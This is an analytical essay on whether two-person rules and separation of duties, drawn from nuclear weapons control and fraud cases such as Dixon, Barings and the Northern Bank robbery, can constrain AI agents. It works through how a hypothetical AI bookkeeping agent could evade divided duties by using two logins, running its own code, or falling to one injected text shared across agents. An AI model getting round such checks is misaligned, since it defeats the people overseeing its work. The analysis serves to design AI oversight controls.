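The two cases differ first on why human checks worked, which is the subject of the fifth premise. Nuclear weapons, payments and audit each offer a way to test that premise. The cases also differ on whether AI systems lack the traits in question and how much that matters, which gives three more points of disagreement.

1. Whether the second person at a nuclear weapon adds protection that locks and screening do not, and whether that protection comes from requiring two parties or from who the two people are.
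2. Whether dividing payments and records stops fraud because no one can complete and hide it alone, or because colleagues are unwilling to join in.
3. Whether an auditor can discover wrongdoing from outside evidence alone, or needs people on the inside who will talk and whose conduct makes sense to another person.
4. Whether screening and deterrence can work on an AI insider, which may have no past to investigate and nothing to lose.
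5. Whether two AI systems count as two people, or as one party with two logins.
6. How much a human checker can really check when the work arrives faster than anyone can read it, or is beyond the checker's understanding.

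## What the two-person rule adds to locks and screening for nuclear weapons

There has never been a known unauthorized launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. The two-person rule often gets much of the credit, but it has always been used alongside other safeguards. The military screens both people, and many weapons also need a code that neither of them holds.

If the second person mattered mainly for holding a key that the first person lacked, a separate machine could do much of the same job. If the critics are right, the protection came from a trained colleague who would notice something odd and did not want to help start a nuclear war. It is also possible that locks provided most of the protection and the second person made little difference, which would suit neither side.

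### When one person became enough

The first atomic bombs hardly needed a two-person rule. According to *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report from the US weapons laboratory Sandia Corporation, crews in the late 1940s kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and needed many hours of complicated work to prepare it for use. During the 1950s, designers sealed the material permanently inside, and the military began keeping many weapons ready for use within minutes. After these changes, one person with access might have been able to do what had once taken a trained crew.

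Fred Iklé, who studied accidental and unauthorized nuclear detonation at the Air Force think tank RAND, recalled that US weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that sometimes just one person, perhaps an airman, might have had access to a weapon (quoted on the blog Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* page). *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more sensors to keep a warhead from firing outside an authorized attack. By Iklé's own account, the study also recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls, so it treated locks and the two-person rule as complements.

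The United States adopted a "two-man rule" in the late 1950s. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, the rule was meant to reduce the risk from "a single deranged officer" or an unauthorized civilian. Screening was supposed to keep such people away from weapons, but Schelling (1960), discussing accidental war, mentioned hints that it might not exclude every psychotic.

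By October 1961 the two-person rule was in use, but Sandia Corporation doubted that it was enough. Its engineers thought that the rule and seals on critical switches both worked well against mistakes but were less reliable against deliberate attempts to set off the weapon. A colleague will probably notice a cable in the wrong socket, but someone who intends harm can wait until the colleague looks away.

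The engineers recommended remotely operated coded switches inside the weapon. These became known as permissive action links, and they keep a weapon from being armed or launched without the right code. The engineers suggested that such a lock might restore the intent of the two-man rule for a weapon system with a crew of one. Whoever holds the code, perhaps hundreds of miles away, is then the second party. It is therefore hard to treat locks and second people as rival explanations of the record, because a lock often gives a distant second person a veto.

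In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, set out what such locks might achieve. Wiesner's memorandum, part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), lists four aims in order of difficulty:

1. Stop an individual psychotic.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for US control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by US or allied forces in a crisis or in combat.
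4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seizes it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures, presumably the two-man rule and screening, already protected against a lone psychotic "at least in part." He expected the available locks to add "further and probably decisive protection" and also to deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. In June Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. Wiesner expected the program to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

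This is about the closest the public documents come to an official estimate of what each measure contributed. It favors the locks, especially against a whole unit acting together, because a second person who has joined a plot won't stop it. But Wiesner was judging equipment that nobody had installed yet, and he had no count of attempts to go on.

Relying on a person also left the weapons vulnerable to force. The United States had put Jupiter missiles in Italy under an arrangement that required a US officer's key. Congressman Chet Holifield thought this was a charade. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) quotes him saying in a closed committee session in February 1961 that the Italians need only hit the officer "with a blackjack" to get the key. They could not have forced a code out of the officer if only headquarters had it.

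### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never work otherwise. Weapons engineers call this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one requirement tend to hurt the other.

The two-person rule makes an unauthorized launch much less likely, but it also makes a valid order somewhat less likely to be carried out. Let *r* be the chance that an officer is alive, awake and willing to turn a key on a valid order, and let *s* be the chance that the officer would turn it without one. If two officers decide independently, requiring both changes *r* to *r*² and *s* to *s*². With *r* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.001, the chance of launching on a valid order falls from 95% to about 90%, while the chance of an unauthorized launch falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. That is a very good trade, but it depends on the officers deciding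 independently. If one officer can usually talk the other into an unauthorized launch, requiring both barely reduces the risk.

Locks involve a similar trade-off, because a weapon is useless if its code fails to arrive. Sandia Corporation warned that coded control might give an enemy a way to disable much of the arsenal. It also argued that better safety could make higher readiness acceptable, so safety and readiness did not always conflict. Wiesner reassured Kennedy that in an emergency headquarters could release the code to the US officer in the field. This would return both readiness and control to their old levels, so what a lock adds depends on who has the code.

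The military did not always accept safeguards that reduced readiness. In a history published by the National Security Archive (2022), former Sandia safety official William Stevens recalled that the Navy long insisted on a removable part without which its shipboard weapons would not work. The local commander held the part until the decision to fire. For submarine-launched ballistic missiles, however, Stevens called such a procedure "intolerable" because of its effect on readiness. President Eisenhower went further to ensure that nuclear weapons could always be used when needed. According to the National Security Archive, he secretly gave top commanders advance instructions for using them if an attack had killed the president or cut off contact, and his successors kept versions of these instructions for years.

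### What the Air Force requires of a pair

The U.S. Air Force calls its version of the rule the "two-person concept." It applies in no-lone zones, which the Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) defines as places where at least two authorized people must be present during any operation or task. Under the current rules, in the *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), units mark these zones at the inner entrance but put up no identifying signs outside.

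Two people qualify as a team only if each has the commander's authorization, certification under the Personnel Reliability Program (the military's screening and monitoring of people who work with nuclear weapons), safety training, and an assignment to the task. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect an incorrect act, as in NIST's definition of two-person control.

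Several smaller rules serve the same purpose. If a plumber has to enter the zone, a full two-person team must escort the plumber, and the escorts must be able to recognize an incorrect act. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. The guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the second person for someone inside.

The Air Force also excludes some people because of what they know. Anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about ways of defeating a weapon's own controls, may not join a team that could reach a weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) allows a visiting commander who has read the studies of how an unauthorized launch might happen to enter a launch control center only while both crew members are awake. These restrictions probably exist because an ordinary partner might not recognize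 what such an expert was doing. This supports the critics' premise that a check works best between people who understand each other's work.

A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if the person touches nothing. Anyone who notices must report it. Team members may sometimes lose sight of a colleague without violating the rule. For instance, someone may use a lavatory inside the zone if at least two other team members remain, the lavatory gives no access to the weapon, and the others know where the person is.

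The stated aim of the two-person rule has become more modest. In 2013 the U.S. Air Force wanted to ensure that a person acting alone "cannot" perform an incorrect or unauthorized act. By 2020 it wanted to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The later wording is more realistic, since a second person can look away or react slowly.

People may break the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens someone's safety or the security of a weapon, but they must report it afterwards. A war exercise does not count as an emergency. For its missile force, the U.S. Air Force also forbids firing a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, even in a real emergency.

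Seals provide a check for the times when nobody is watching. A team fastens a wire and a marked or numbered seal to a switch or panel, and a broken or altered seal shows that someone may have tampered with it. Missile crews inspect these seals at every change of crew. The 2013 rules also separated duties by barring the people who stored the seals and marking tools from installing seals. Otherwise an installer could open a panel and replace its seal with a perfect copy. Seals do not prevent tampering, but they can reveal it to an honest inspector hours later, even if the second person missed it.

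### Launching a Minuteman

The Minuteman is the US land-based nuclear missile, and its launch procedure is the most familiar example of the two-person rule. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the Cold War version at a launch control center called Delta One. With the two padlocks on the safe, which other accounts of the missile force describe, it went like this:

1. An alarm sounds, and a coded message orders a launch. The two officers verify that it is authentic.
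2. They open a small red safe that has two padlocks, one for each officer, and take out two launch keys.
3. Each officer puts a key into a separate console. The commander calls out the letters and numbers of the code, and the deputy checks and repeats them.
4. They turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
5. A second "vote" arrives from another launch control center or an airborne command center, and the missiles launch.

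The older Titan II missile had keys too far apart for one person to turn together (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). Minuteman crews now have more switches to turn. They first enable the missile, a step that Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol. To cast a launch vote, they must then turn a key and three other switches simultaneously. This takes four hands, so each operator uses both of theirs (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

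Distance and extra switches prevent one officer from acting alone, but not from threatening or persuading the other. Other crews protect against that. The U.S. Air Force normally requires at least two control centers to monitor each missile and be able to block its launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must start blocking it immediately. If only one center can still monitor and block, the Air Force usually removes the launch codes from that center's equipment, so its crew can stop a launch but not start one.

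A single launch vote also starts a timer, which must run for at least 30 minutes so that other crews can notice the vote and block it. Such a timer only makes sense if one crew's vote can eventually take effect when nobody objects. That would preserve the "always" side of the dilemma, because an attack might leave only one control center working. Both officers in a center must agree to the vote, but the other centers can only stop it by objecting in time, so it could take effect because nobody there was paying attention.

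One of the two officers on a launch crew may sleep on duty. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* dates this arrangement to staff cuts in the mid-1970s, when the Air Force also changed the equipment to prevent a launch by one crew member. Both officers must be awake if, for example, the container of authentication codes is unlocked, the seals on a critical component are in doubt, or an ordinary visitor is present. The rest of the time, the Air Force evidently relies on locks and seals in place of a second officer keeping watch, but a launch still requires both officers.

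The table compares what each safeguard can do on its own.

| What goes wrong | A coded lock, with the code held elsewhere | A second person |
|---|---|---|
| One officer tries to use a weapon | Prevents it unless the officer can bypass the lock | Can refuse to help and raise the alarm |
| One technician damages a weapon on purpose | Does little | Can notice and intervene |
| Two colleagues plot together | Prevents use by both | Is part of the plot |
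| A crew moves a live weapon by mistake | Does not prevent the move | Can catch the mistake by looking |
| A president gives a reckless but valid order | Opens, because the code comes with the order | Can only disobey |

### A clean record with no known attempts

In a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), Elise Rowan describes close calls involving accidents and false alarms, but knows of none involving a deliberate unauthorized launch. The lack of such cases makes the safety record worse evidence about the safeguards, though it may still be reassuring.

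Suppose the safeguards faced *n* independent attempts and stopped them all. We could then be 95% confident that the chance of an attempt getting through was below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This limit is about 1% for 300 attempts and about 10% for 30. For three it is 63%, so stopping three attempts is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. If there were no attempts, we can't tell from the record how well the safeguards would stop one.

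Accidents have tested some of the safeguards against unintended detonation. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming sequence, and a single switch in the "safe" position prevented a detonation. Engineers learned which safeguards had failed and how little protection was left. Nobody has published a comparable account of an officer who tried to launch a missile and whose colleague refused to take part.

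The two-person rule might have prevented attempts at unauthorized launches, since an officer who knows that a launch takes another person may never try. This deterrence would leave no trace. Screening could also prevent attempts, as could most people's reluctance to kill millions, so the absence of unauthorized launches doesn't show how much each contributed. Secrecy makes their effects even harder to separate, because the government might not disclose a failed attempt.

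Deliberately looking for weaknesses is more informative. A review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member could cause a launch by tampering with metal shields around sensitive circuits, according to the National Security Archive. A second key would not have helped, because the tampering bypassed the keys. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes to equipment and procedures. On bombers, the fix did involve a second person. Safety experts worried that arming a bomb was too easy, so they added a separate cockpit switch that required a second crew member to confirm the intention to release it.

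The U.S. Air Force still carries out such reviews. Its *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) sets out how it looks for weaknesses in weapons already in service and for ways to fix them. These studies probably contain better evidence of what the second person adds than the public record, but the Air Force restricts access to them for good reason.

### Many people present at Minot

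On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a B-52, believing the warheads were dummies. The bomber flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day. The missiles sat unguarded for hours, as the National Security Archive notes, and the Air Force did not know for about a day and a half that they were missing from storage.

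Several groups had a chance to catch the mistake. One crew took the missiles out of storage, another moved them, and others loaded and guarded the aircraft. Each group should have checked the warheads or the paperwork. Before takeoff, an officer on the bomber inspected only one of the two sets of missiles, which happened to be the set with dummy warheads. Airmen at Barksdale finally noticed the live warheads.

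These checks were evidently not independent, because people relied on the work of whoever had handled the missiles before them. The political scientist Scott Sagan has written about this danger of adding guards. The crews had enough people present to satisfy the two-person rule, but nobody did the checking it also required.

Nobody at Minot meant any harm, so the incident is weak evidence of how these crews would have responded to a saboteur. But Sandia's engineers had considered the rule effective against honest mistakes like this one. The case weakens the claim that a second party provides protection merely by being there. It gives the critics little support either, since these were screened, trained people with careers to lose.

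### The argument aboard B-59

The best-known story of one person preventing nuclear war comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, US ships were dropping small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, had lost contact with Moscow and was dangerously hot inside. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo.

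In the popular version, a launch needed the consent of three officers, and Savitsky and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, agreed but Vasily Arkhipov refused. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be traveling on B-59. Much of the story comes from Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer aboard. But Orlov said that Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after consulting the other two officers, rather than by a two-to-one vote. A captain from another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. Arkhipov's own account put the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when US aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby.

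If the popular version is right, a two-person rule would have failed, because two officers had already agreed to launch. In that version, a third officer who happened to be aboard prevented the launch because he had the judgment and standing to refuse. If Orlov's version is right, the officers may never have reached a formal decision about the torpedo, and a conversation with trusted colleagues was enough to calm the captain. Either version supports the critics, because a second key in a launch console cannot do what Arkhipov is supposed to have done. But a disputed recollection of one incident is weak evidence of how two-person rules usually work.

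### The order itself

These rules govern how people carry out an order, but none requires two people to give it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948 and the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024. President Kennedy remarked in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this power and that it was simply a result of history. In a survey that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the arrangement.

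In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him, maintaining that a launch officer did not need to know this. Launch officers must verify that an order is authentic, but the procedures give them no way to determine whether it is wise.

The military thus wants both officers to refuse an unauthorized order and carry out an authorized one. This complicates the critics' argument from conscience, because the military relied on the two-person rule more than any other organization, yet treated moral hesitation about authorized orders as disqualifying. Its reason was that an enemy who expected crews to hesitate might not be deterred. Officers could still disobey, but nobody designed the system to depend on their doing so.

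Requiring a second approval at the top would close this gap, but it would somewhat weaken the "always" side of the dilemma. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, considers how concentrated this authority should be in all nine nuclear-armed states. The practical lesson for any two-person rule, including one that covers AI agents, is to ask where the instruction comes from, because two agents that only check whether an order is authentic will both carry out a disastrous order if it is authentic.

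### Separating the person from the lock

Historical comparisons are unlikely to show how much the second person adds, because there is no known unauthorized use in any of the groups one could compare. This is true both of weapons that had a lock but only one operator, such as those on single-seat aircraft, and of weapons that had many operators but no such lock, such as the missiles on US submarines before the 1990s. The Air Force's reports of two-person violations would be more useful, because they record how often someone was alone with a chance to tamper. But they would not show what that person would have done, or whether a partner would have noticed.

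A staged test could show how much the two-person rule depends on the second party being a person. Evaluators could ask a technician to slip an unauthorized step into work on a training weapon, and then vary the second party: a qualified colleague, a colleague who does not know the job, or a separate automated monitor. In some trials, the technician could also try to persuade the second party to go along. If the monitor caught as many attempts as the qualified colleague, that would support the view that the rule mainly needs two separate parties. If the colleague did much better, especially against persuasion or an unfamiliar trick, that would suggest the rule depends more on the person.

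## How dividing payments and records stops fraud, and how it fails

Fraud should be a better test of divided duties than nuclear weapons, because employees steal often enough for researchers to study the thefts. If the structural argument is right, dividing responsibility for a payment will restrain an AI agent as well as it restrains a person, however clever the agent is. Critics predict that an agent could get around the division if the second party lacks a human colleague's reluctance to help.

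Both sides expect trouble when one person holds every function. They disagree about what happens once somebody has divided the job.

### Rules a computer can enforce

In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned bookkeepers' practices into rules for computers. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that armies mostly worry about who can read a secret, while businesses worry more about who can change a record. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* documents a workshop that computer scientists held in response that October.

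In the model, constrained data are records whose accuracy matters, such as a town's ledger and its list of approved suppliers. Users can change these records only by running a certified procedure, a program that someone has examined and found to keep the records consistent. A procedure for paying an invoice, for example, must reduce the bank balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount. Anything from outside, such as an emailed invoice, is unconstrained until a certified procedure accepts it. Verification procedures periodically check that the constrained data are still correct, for instance by comparing the ledger with the bank balance.

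Together these rules support a simple proof. Suppose a verification procedure finds the records consistent on Monday morning, and every certified procedure leaves consistent records consistent. Then the records will still be consistent on Friday, no matter how many procedures people have run or in what order. The proof doesn't depend on who ran them or why.

Consistent records can still be false, because the payment procedure would post a bill from an invented supplier without error. To guard against this, Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties. The computer keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and blocks everything else. It also writes every transaction to a log that users can add to but not alter.

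Another rule is that whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Otherwise a programmer could add a line to the payment program that diverts some of the money, certify the program and then run it. Under the rule, someone else has to run it. That is only a modest obstacle if the other person is an honest clerk who doesn't look closely at the result, so the rule works best when the clerk would notice a wrong payment.

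### Either role, but not both on one invoice

The simplest way to separate duties is to give each employee one fixed role, which Clark and Wilson called static separation. In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland pointed out that real offices are more flexible. In their example, a purchasing department handles each invoice in three steps. A data entry clerk enters it, a purchasing officer verifies that the goods arrived at the agreed price, and a supervisor authorizes payment. When paperwork piles up, an idle purchasing officer will enter some invoices too, but never verifies the ones he or she entered.

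Nash and Poland turned this practice into a rule that lets a user carry out a step on an item if they have permission for that type of step and have carried out no other step on that item. This is a form of dynamic separation, because what a person may do depends on what they have already done.

To enforce the rule, the computer attaches a label to each invoice, with a space for each step. On the town's $8,000 salt invoice, all three spaces are first marked "not yet executed." When a purchasing officer enters the invoice, the computer records the officer's login name in the first space. If the same officer then tries to verify the invoice, the computer finds the name on the label and blocks the attempt. A second officer compares the invoice with the delivery note and verifies it, and a supervisor authorizes the payment. The two officers can swap roles on the next invoice.

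Nash and Poland also allowed for lunch breaks, when the only person present who may authorize a payment might already have verified the invoice and so be barred from authorizing it. A colleague who is allowed to verify can then repeat that step, and the colleague's name replaces the original one on the label. They compared this to crossing out a signature on a document so that someone else can sign and take responsibility. Without such an arrangement, they expected staff to get round the rule by "borrowing" passwords.

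### An agent with two logins

An AI agent can join this system as another user, and the rules will restrain it as long as it uses one login and the certified procedures. Agents with several permissions are harder to restrain. The table shows how each kind of separation would apply to an agent that handles invoices for the town.

| What the agent does | Fixed roles, with Clark and Wilson's rules | Nash and Poland's dynamic rule |
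|---|---|---|
| Enters the salt invoice and verifies it with the same login | Refuses, because a login has only one of the two roles | Refuses, because the login is already on the label |
| Enters one invoice and verifies another that a clerk entered | Refuses | Allows, as intended |
| Enters the salt invoice with one login and verifies it with another | Allows | Allows |
| Adds a fake supplier, then verifies that supplier's invoice after a clerk enters it | Refuses if adding suppliers is a separate role | Allows, because the supplier record and the invoice are different items |
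| Writes a payment program and runs it | Refuses, if someone else has to certify the program | Does not address it |

The third row is the most serious. A company might give an agent separate logins for the purchasing and payment systems because they came from different vendors. Or a supervisor going on holiday might let the agent approve routine invoices from the supervisor's own account. In both cases the label would show two names, although one agent had made both decisions. The lunch-break procedure makes this worse, because an agent could repeat its first step with a second login. That would take the first login off the label and free it for the next step.

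The last row matters because many agents can write and run their own code. An agent that runs its own code directly on the ledger is in effect certifying its own procedures.

Better administration can fix most of these problems. The town could treat all the logins one agent can use as a single user, extend the label to cover the supplier's record as well as the invoice, and let the agent change the ledger only through procedures it can't edit. These fixes require somebody to know every login the agent can use, but they don't depend on the agent having a conscience, which supports the case for structural controls.

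Some two-person controls have also let one person act under two identities. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a handheld device that banks used to authorize payment messages. It required approval from one officer on a "Green" team and one on a "Yellow" team, and separate managers were supposed to choose which officers were on duty. For small branches, however, the manufacturer suggested that a manager could also act as an authorizing officer, using a second identity on the device. Nash and Poland presumed that some security authorities had accepted this because, with adequate outside controls, nobody in a small branch could conceal an improper switch between roles. If so, the protection came partly from colleagues in the same room, and they would not see an AI agent change logins.

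### What the fraud examiners' figures show

The largest regular survey of workplace fraud comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. (Tips were the most common way of detecting one.)

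ACFE asked about 18 controls and compared organizations that had each control with organizations that did not. On average, median losses were 37% lower where a control was in place. These are some of the controls with the largest differences:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
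| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

Separation of duties is not one of the 18 controls, so the survey has no figure for how much it reduces losses. The closest evidence is investigators' opinions of the main weakness behind each fraud. They blamed a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases and a lack of management review in 18%. In another 19%, controls existed but someone had overridden them. An organization can therefore divide duties correctly in its rules and still lose money because someone with enough authority ignores them.

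These comparisons also can't show how much a control saves. Suppose ten companies each have one thief. Five of them use surprise audits, which uncover thefts of $10,000, $20,000, $50,000, $200,000 and $1 million. The other five suffer the same thefts but notice only the three largest. The median known loss is $50,000 at the companies with surprise audits and $200,000 at the others. The audits would appear to have cut losses by three quarters, although they saved nothing.

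The survey could also understate a control's effect. A control that deters theft leaves no case to report, and the survey covers only organizations where fraud occurred. Well-run companies probably also have more controls and hire more carefully, so it is hard to tell how much any single control helps.

ACFE's sample also leaves out every thief who went unnoticed. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case he or she had recently investigated, and accepted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who did it. The unnoticed thefts are the most relevant cases for predicting what a capable AI agent could hide.

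The figures on collusion speak more directly to the dispute:

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can bypass controls together. That is plausible, but a large theft may also need more people. Senior staff, who cause larger losses on average, may also find it easier to recruit accomplices.

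Nearly half of the known frauds involved at least two people, so colleagues don't always refuse to help. But we can't infer from this how often they refuse. Ten cases of collusion could mean that 1,000 would-be thieves each asked a colleague for help, or that only 20 did. Colleagues' reluctance would be an excellent safeguard in the first case but worth little in the second, so replacing a colleague with a compliant AI system would do far more harm in the first.

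Among the people who joined the main perpetrator, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. Median losses were higher when these outsiders took part than when employees colluded only with one another. Dividing duties inside the town hall is less useful if the salt company is part of the fraud, because the company won't complain that the town hasn't paid.

### The comptroller who collected the mail

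Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, stole $53.7 million from the city over two decades. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell*, states that she "handled all of the finances." She held all four functions described in the invoice example.

In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She moved money into it through the city's other accounts and spent it on, among other things, quarter horses. U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois' *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* describes what she did on one day in September 2009:

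1. She wrote checks for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city accounts and deposited both in a third.
2. She wrote a $350,000 check on the third account, payable to "Treasurer," and deposited it in her secret account.
3. She created a false invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project, to explain the $350,000 to the auditors.
4. She moved $225,000 to her horse business to cover a check for a horse named Pizzazzy Lady.

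She made 159 such invoices in all. When the city ran short of money, she blamed the economy and late payments from the state.

The city had no second person receiving its bank statements. Crundwell collected the city's mail herself, and when she was away she had a relative or another employee pick it up and set her mail aside, so for years nobody discovered the fraud in her absence. In 2011 she took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four weeks of paid vacation, and a city clerk, Kathe Swanson, took over her duties. According to a case study from the University of New Mexico, Swanson normally asked the bank only for the accounts that Crundwell named. This time she was in a hurry and asked for all of them. She found an account she had never heard of and took the records to the mayor, who hadn't heard of it either.

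Crundwell's case supports the structural argument about as strongly as one case can. Exposing her fraud only required someone to see a bank statement that had not passed through her hands. Nobody had to understand her motives, distrust her or be especially brave. If an AI agent keeps the books, it is likewise worth asking whether anyone sees financial information that the agent did not select.

### Trading and settlement at Barings

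Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank. He was supposed to make low-risk profits from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Instead he bet on the direction of Japanese markets and hid his losses in a secret account, number 88888.

A trading firm normally separates its front office, which makes trades, from its back office, which confirms and settles them. At Barings, Nick Leeson ran both. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the official British inquiry, explains that this let him trade without authority and then alter the records of his trades. The inquiry did not establish his motives or whether he acted alone, but it could still identify the missing control.

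Barings already knew about this weakness. In 1994 its internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but the bank didn't do it. The hidden losses were about £208 million at the end of that year, according to The Independent. By 27 February 1995 they had reached £827 million, more than twice the whole group's capital, and closing out Leeson's remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. A quarter of the losses came on a single day. The inquiry concluded that Barings could probably have saved itself by acting at any time before February.

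Separate offices might not have been enough to stop Leeson. Barings in London supplied most of the money he lost, so he already needed a second party's agreement. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that London sent the money without independently checking whether the requests were valid (Hansard, 1995). Barings thought it was lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral, and its managers did not ask why. They also believed that Leeson was extraordinarily profitable. A back-office manager who trusted Leeson as much as London did might have approved the same trades.

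Barings therefore partly supports both sides. Combining the two jobs made the concealment possible, which fits the structural case. But dividing them only gives someone the chance to discover a problem, and managers in London had that chance for months. The losses also grew quickly, which suggests that checking an AI agent's accounts at the end of each month may be too late. A hard limit on how much Leeson could borrow or bet would have worked even if nobody had been paying attention.

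### Two keyholders under one threat

On December 20, 2004, robbers took £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast. Its vault needed two keyholders, and that evening they were Kevin McMullan and Chris Ward.

The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* gives the prosecution's account. The night before the robbery, one group of men took over Ward's home and held his family there. Another group went to McMullan's house dressed as police officers, put a gun to his head, and took his wife away. The gang told both men how the robbery would work and sent them to their jobs the next day with mobile phones. That evening Ward carried a bag of cash out to a man at a bus stop. Later the two men loaded the rest into a van, which left and returned 15 minutes later for a second load.

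Prosecutors charged Ward with helping the gang, alleging that he had changed the rota to put himself on duty with McMullan. They later accepted that the change had resulted from a chance decision by management, and the court acquitted him in 2008.

Dual control protects a vault from one dishonest keyholder and from a gang that has captured only one. Here the gang threatened both keyholders at once, so neither man had to be corrupt, and the second key did little more than make the gang go to a second house. The bank lacked a second party whom the gang could not reach, such as someone at another site who had to release the lock remotely and whose name the branch did not know. Keeping the rota secret would also have helped. Ward's lawyer told the court that the rota hung inside a door where 35 to 40 staff could see it, as could cleaners, security guards and a delivery company's workers, according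 to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*. He also said that a panic alarm was not connected.

Human traits made this check weaker. The robbers succeeded because the keyholders cared about their families, and nobody can take an AI agent's wife hostage. But an attacker who finds a piece of text that makes one AI agent release money may be able to send it to the second agent as well, with much less effort than a kidnapping. If both agents run on the same model, it will probably work on both. (How likely two systems are to fail together depends on what they share, which is a subject of its own.)

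### Sending the clerk on holiday

Many frauds need constant attention. Suppose a cashier pockets a customer's $500 payment on Monday. On Tuesday the cashier credits a second customer's $500 to the first customer's account, and on Wednesday uses a third customer's payment to cover the second. Accountants call this lapping. If the cashier goes away for two weeks, a replacement who credits each payment correctly will leave one customer's account $500 short, and that customer may complain.

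The mandatory vacations that Washington's state auditor recommends make use of this. The absence must be long enough to include the events that would expose a fraud, such as the arrival of a monthly statement, and the employee must not be able to log in from home. Someone else must do the employee's work, because a fraud can survive two weeks in which invoices pile up. Crundwell's earlier vacations show that the replacement must also get information directly from its source.

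Job rotation moves people between jobs for longer periods. It brings in someone new to look at the records and makes collusion harder to arrange. The RGL250 used a daily version of this idea. Suppose a bank has six officers on the Green team and six on the Yellow team, and managers choose one from each at random every morning. A particular corrupt pair, with one officer on each team, will be on duty together one day in 36 on average. Clark and Wilson wrote that such arrangements aim to ensure that "any proposed collusion is only safe by chance." A patient pair can still wait for the right day, but they can't rely on being on duty the next morning to cover up what they did.

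In ACFE's survey, only 27% of the organizations that suffered a fraud had job rotation or mandatory vacation, and only 8% of those with fewer than 100 employees did. Organizations with these measures lost less, which fits the explanation above, but ACFE combines the two measures, and the comparison has the same weaknesses as the others. ACFE also lists refusing to take vacations among the warning signs associated with the longest frauds.

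### What a substitute model would find

A town could similarly replace its AI bookkeeper with a different model for a month. This would be easier than sending an employee away, because the town could do it without notice and as often as it liked. It could also have the substitute redo last year's books from copies of the invoices and compare them with the originals, which few employers could afford to do with people.

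The substitute would have a good chance of exposing anything the first model had to keep doing. If the first model entered a false adjustment whenever the ledger did not match the bank, the mismatches would appear as soon as the adjustments stopped. The substitute might also flag a payment that the first model had always treated as routine. And the job could fail under the substitute, revealing that the first model had been using permissions nobody remembered granting.

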